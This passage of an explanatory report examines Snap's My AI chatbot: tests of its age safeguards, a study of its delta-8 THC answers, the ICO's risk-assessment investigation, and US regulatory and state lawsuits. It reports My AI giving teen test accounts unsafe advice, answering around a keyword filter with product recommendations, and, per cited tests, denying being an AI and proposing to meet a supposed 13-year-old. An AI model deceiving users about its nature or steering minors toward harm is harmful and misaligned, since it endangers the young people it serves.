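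If the test accounts had minors' birthdates, Snap was using the age signal to tell the model that the user was under 18, and the model gave the advice anyway. If the testers only presented themselves as teenagers in the chat, My AI was still failing to act on what users revealed about their age, as it had in March 2023. In either case, the safeguard did not reliably prevent the kind of answer that had caused the original criticism.

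The reviewers also found that many replies reinforced sexism, ageism and cultural stereotypes, and that these replies were unlikely to trigger My AI's safeguards. Snap had said it was looking for non-conforming language, which it defined to include biased statements. The reviewers go too far when they state that My AI has "already caused real world harm", because their examples are of advice to test accounts.

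In a second test, LoParco, Tillett and colleagues questioned My AI between August 2024 and January 2025 about delta-8, an intoxicating cannabis product with few regulations in the United States, and sorted the replies by theme. Their study, *Snapchat Artificial Intelligence as an Information Source on Delta-8 THC* (Journal of Adolescent Health, 2025), found that My AI blocked results about "weed" and "THC" but answered questions about delta-8.

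The chatbot described delta-8's relaxing and euphoric effects and reasons for using it, such as pain relief and reducing anxiety. It also covered where to buy it and which products to choose. It mentioned risks, including a faster heart rate, contamination and inaccurate labels, but it cited no sources, and the researchers judged that it portrayed delta-8 favorably overall. My AI also encouraged follow-up questions, which largely determined the themes, so a user who started with a general question could end up with product recommendations they hadn't planned to ask for.

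This pattern looks like the result of a word list, because a filter that recognized the subject would probably have treated delta-8 and weed alike. The study is therefore relevant to the detection tools in the April post, which Snap said were scanning for references to illicit drug use. But delta-8's uncertain legal position gives Snap a possible defense, because a product that is legal in some places may not count as an illicit drug under its rules. The study is much weaker evidence about the age signal, since its abstract does not give the ages on the accounts. LoParco and colleagues described what young people might read rather than how My AI treats a user whose account gives their age as 15.

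Utah's Division of Consumer Protection investigated Snapchat using test accounts with ages set to 13 and 15, News From The States reported. Such accounts are well suited to checking the age signal. But Utah was investigating many Snapchat features, and without results for My AI specifically, they can't be treated as a test of the April safeguards.

### How the ICO obtained Snap's risk assessments

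The ICO's investigation was about a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which UK law requires a company to write before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The DPIA must describe the processing, assess its risks and whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out measures to address the risks.

Snap made the first approach to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in March 2023, when it asked for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda. The meeting took place on 20 April, the day after every UK user got the chatbot. When the ICO asked informally for the data protection impact assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. The ICO formally demanded all versions on 19 May and had unredacted copies of four versions by 5 June. It opened an investigation on 23 June.

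| DPIA | Date | Timing | Remaining risk recorded for users aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 February 2023 | Three days before the launch to subscribers | High |
| Second | 13 April 2023 | Nine days after the April post, six days before the release to all users | High |
| Third | 19 May 2023 | The day of the ICO's formal demand | High |
| Fourth | 26 May 2023 | The day Snap gave this version to the ICO | High |
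| Fifth | 22 November 2023 | Seven weeks after the ICO's provisional notice | No high risks remaining |

### The "high" risk that Snap called a mistake

In each of the first four versions of its risk assessment, Snap rated harm to users aged 13 to 17 as probable and significant. It rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as high and marked it "accepted". UK law requires a company that reaches this conclusion to consult the ICO before it starts processing the data, which Snap had not done.

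Snap said the entry was wrong. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that the remaining risk to children had been assessed as medium at a series of meetings between 22 and 24 February 2023. According to Snap, someone recorded it incorrectly in the first DPIA, and the mistake was carried into the later versions "without anyone in the team noticing".

The ICO accepted this with reservations. It noted some inconsistency in what Snap had told it about the process, and remarked that such an important error had survived four rounds of a procedure Snap called rigorous. Its acceptance settled the legal question, because Snap had a duty to consult the ICO only if a high risk remained.

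Even on Snap's account, the episode suggests that the company did not use these documents carefully. The rating for teenagers was one of the most important entries in the assessment. If nobody noticed the error in April, when Snap was about to give My AI to millions more people, the DPIA probably had little influence on that decision.

### The second DPIA and the April post

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out provisional findings and gives the recipient a chance to respond. The ICO proposed to stop Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap produced a DPIA that the regulator confirmed was compliant. In practice, this would have switched off the chatbot in the UK.

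In its first two DPIAs, Snap wrote that the risks would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17. The ICO provisionally faulted both for listing no additional measures for that age group. Yet Snap finished the second one on 13 April, nine days after its public post had announced the age signal and the planned view for parents.

This does not show that the safeguards did not exist. Snap later described the age signal to the ICO in some detail, and it added My AI to Family Center. Snap also said that its detailed privacy and risk assessments were in separate internal documents, so it may have discussed measures for teenagers there. The ICO directed this criticism only at the first two versions, and Snap may have added some measures in May.

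Still, a company should use a DPIA to work out whether its safeguards are adequate for the risks. When Snap announced the age signal in April, its DPIA did not yet cover it. The assessment therefore could not show whether the signal was enough to protect a 13-year-old, or what Snap would do if the model's responses did not reflect it.

The notice also discussed a warning that Snap had removed from My AI's introductory message, which had told users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Between May and December 2023, the warning appeared only on a support page, and Snap had not explained the move. Users were sharing sensitive information during this period. The ICO cited Snap's own log of problem responses as evidence that My AI was handling data about ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Snap introduced a revised message in December.

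### What the ICO decided

Snap submitted written arguments on 3 November and the fifth DPIA on 22 November, and its executives attended a hearing in December. The new version was far more thorough. In it, Snap analyzed seven general risks, including harmful or misleading replies and the possibility that teenagers might become isolated by relying heavily on the chatbot for emotional support. For each risk, Snap explained its rating, its safeguards and the alternatives it had rejected. In a separate part, it assessed My AI against all 15 principles of the UK's code for online services that children are likely to use.

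On 21 May 2024 the ICO closed the case without enforcement action. It found that Snap had a compliant data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as of 22 November 2023, almost nine months after My AI launched. The ICO described the risk assessment in earlier versions of the DPIA as "cursory", but it did not make its provisional findings about those versions final, so it never formally ruled that Snap broke the law by launching with an inadequate assessment.

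The ICO judged the quality of Snap's risk assessment, not the safety of My AI's answers, so a company can pass this kind of review by carefully describing safeguards that work badly. Snap had argued, for example, that people would if anything be more cautious about what they told My AI than about what they typed into other online services. The ICO accepted that Snap had considered the question but took no position on whether Snap was right. It also made no finding on whether Snap's wider use of My AI data complied with UK law.

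### The FTC's referral

The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced on 16 January 2025 that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Department of Justice. It said the complaint concerned risks and harms to young users, and that its investigation had given it reason to believe Snap was violating the law or about to do so. This is the threshold for bringing a case, not a finding that Snap broke the law. The FTC did not publish the complaint, so it is not known what evidence the complaint used or whether it relied on the April 2023 post.

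Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who had not taken part in the vote, objected to the referral. He argued that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Snap also raised the First Amendment, and said the complaint was inaccurate and lacked concrete evidence of harm. Ferguson became the agency's chairman a few days later. The Justice Department does not appear to have filed the case since, so the allegations remain untested in court.

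### Utah's lawsuit

Utah began investigating Snap in 2023, with a subpoena that covered My AI and other features. On 22 May 2025 its attorney general warned Snap that the state might sue. Snap sued first, on 19 June, asking a federal court to block the state's case. Utah filed its suit in state court on 30 June. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind under the state's consumer privacy act.

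The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* is mostly about Snapchat's design and its use by sexual predators and drug dealers. The state also alleges that Snap released My AI "without proper testing and safety protocols" and misled families about its safety. The complaint contrasts Snap's statement that My AI is "designed with safety in mind" with its warnings that the chatbot's replies may be biased, misleading or harmful.

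The complaint's introduction supports the allegation of bad advice with the two March 2023 tests, citing a magazine article from that month. The tests are relevant to whether Snap tested My AI adequately before launch, but they cannot show whether the April safeguards worked because they were done before those safeguards.

The internal messages that became public in July 2025 also concern the release of My AI. In them, according to News From The States, senior engineering managers called the rollout "reckless" because of insufficient testing. This is hard to reconcile with Snap's statement to the ICO that its February 2023 meetings had found all high risks effectively mitigated. However, the state chose the messages to support its case, and the managers may have been wrong. A court would need to see the rest of the discussion and Snap's test results to decide which account is more accurate.

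On privacy, Utah alleged in its May letter that Snap shares My AI conversations with OpenAI, which stores them for up to 30 days, and that Snap's sign-up pages and privacy policy do not name OpenAI. The sharing is hardly in doubt, since Snap described it to the ICO, so the dispute is about disclosure. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), Snap points out that its privacy policy says it may share users' information with service providers. The court may have to decide whether that general phrase is enough to tell a teenager that another company will receive the conversation.

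Snap argues more broadly that Utah is trying to use a lawsuit to impose the age checks that a federal judge blocked when the state legislature tried to require them. A spokesperson told TechBuzz News (2025) that Snap had "no higher priority than the safety of Snapchatters" and had built in safety features from the beginning.

The company also argues that My AI's answers are protected speech. It says that choosing a model's training data and later adjusting its behavior are expressive decisions, much like an editor's. Snap concedes that the law on this is still new. If courts accepted the argument, states could struggle to penalize bad advice from a chatbot. The argument is weaker against the privacy claim, which concerns where Snap sent users' messages and what it told those users.

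On 24 March 2026 a federal judge, Jill Parrish, dismissed Snap's suit because it risked interfering with the state's case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). Utah's claims therefore stayed in state court. The dismissal was a procedural victory for Utah, and no judge in this dispute has ruled on whether Snap misled anyone or whether My AI was unsafe.

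### West Virginia's lawsuit

West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, sued Snap in Kanawha County on 5 November 2026. The suit came shortly before the anniversary of the death of Bryce Tate, a 15-year-old whom investigators described as a victim of sextortion (McElhinny, 2026, *West Virginia attorney general sues Snapchat over teen sextortion deaths*). His death is central to the state's wider case against Snapchat, but the allegations about it do not involve My AI.

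Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) gives the fullest published summary of the chatbot claims. The state alleges that Snap first tried My AI on paying subscribers, including thousands of teenagers, and gave it to all users after only a short period of testing. Like Utah, the state relies on the March 2023 conversations. It also cites reported tests in which the chatbot denied being an AI, claimed to be a real 25-year-old man and proposed meeting a supposed 13-year-old. That would be a more serious failure than any of the advice in the earlier tests. Bot Mutiny does not date the reported tests, so it is unclear whether the age signal was in use at the time.

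West Virginia further alleges that My AI can access a child's location even in Ghost Mode, a setting that hides it from friends. This is compatible with what Snap told the ICO about sending the user's city or region to OpenAI, because a separate permission on the phone controls what location data Snap receives. The state still has a reasonable point, because a teenager who turns on Ghost Mode could easily assume that it also hides their location from the chatbot.

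According to Bot Mutiny, the state also alleges that Snap's chief executive directed that Family Center give parents "visibility but not control". The view of My AI that Snap promised parents in the April post fits that description, but Snap's later decision to let them turn the chatbot off does not.

West Virginia is asking for civil penalties, a permanent injunction and court-ordered safety changes. The attorney general's announcement contains no response from Snap. A month after the filing, the claims remain unproven.

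The April post plays only a small part in these disputes. Utah and West Virginia both accuse Snap of misleading the public about safety, and the post contains a precise public claim, the 0.01% figure. Yet neither the introduction to Utah's complaint nor Bot Mutiny's summary of West Virginia's complaint mentions the post. Snap also made little use of its April announcements. When it listed its protections for minors in the federal suit, the only one specific to My AI was the parental control it added later.
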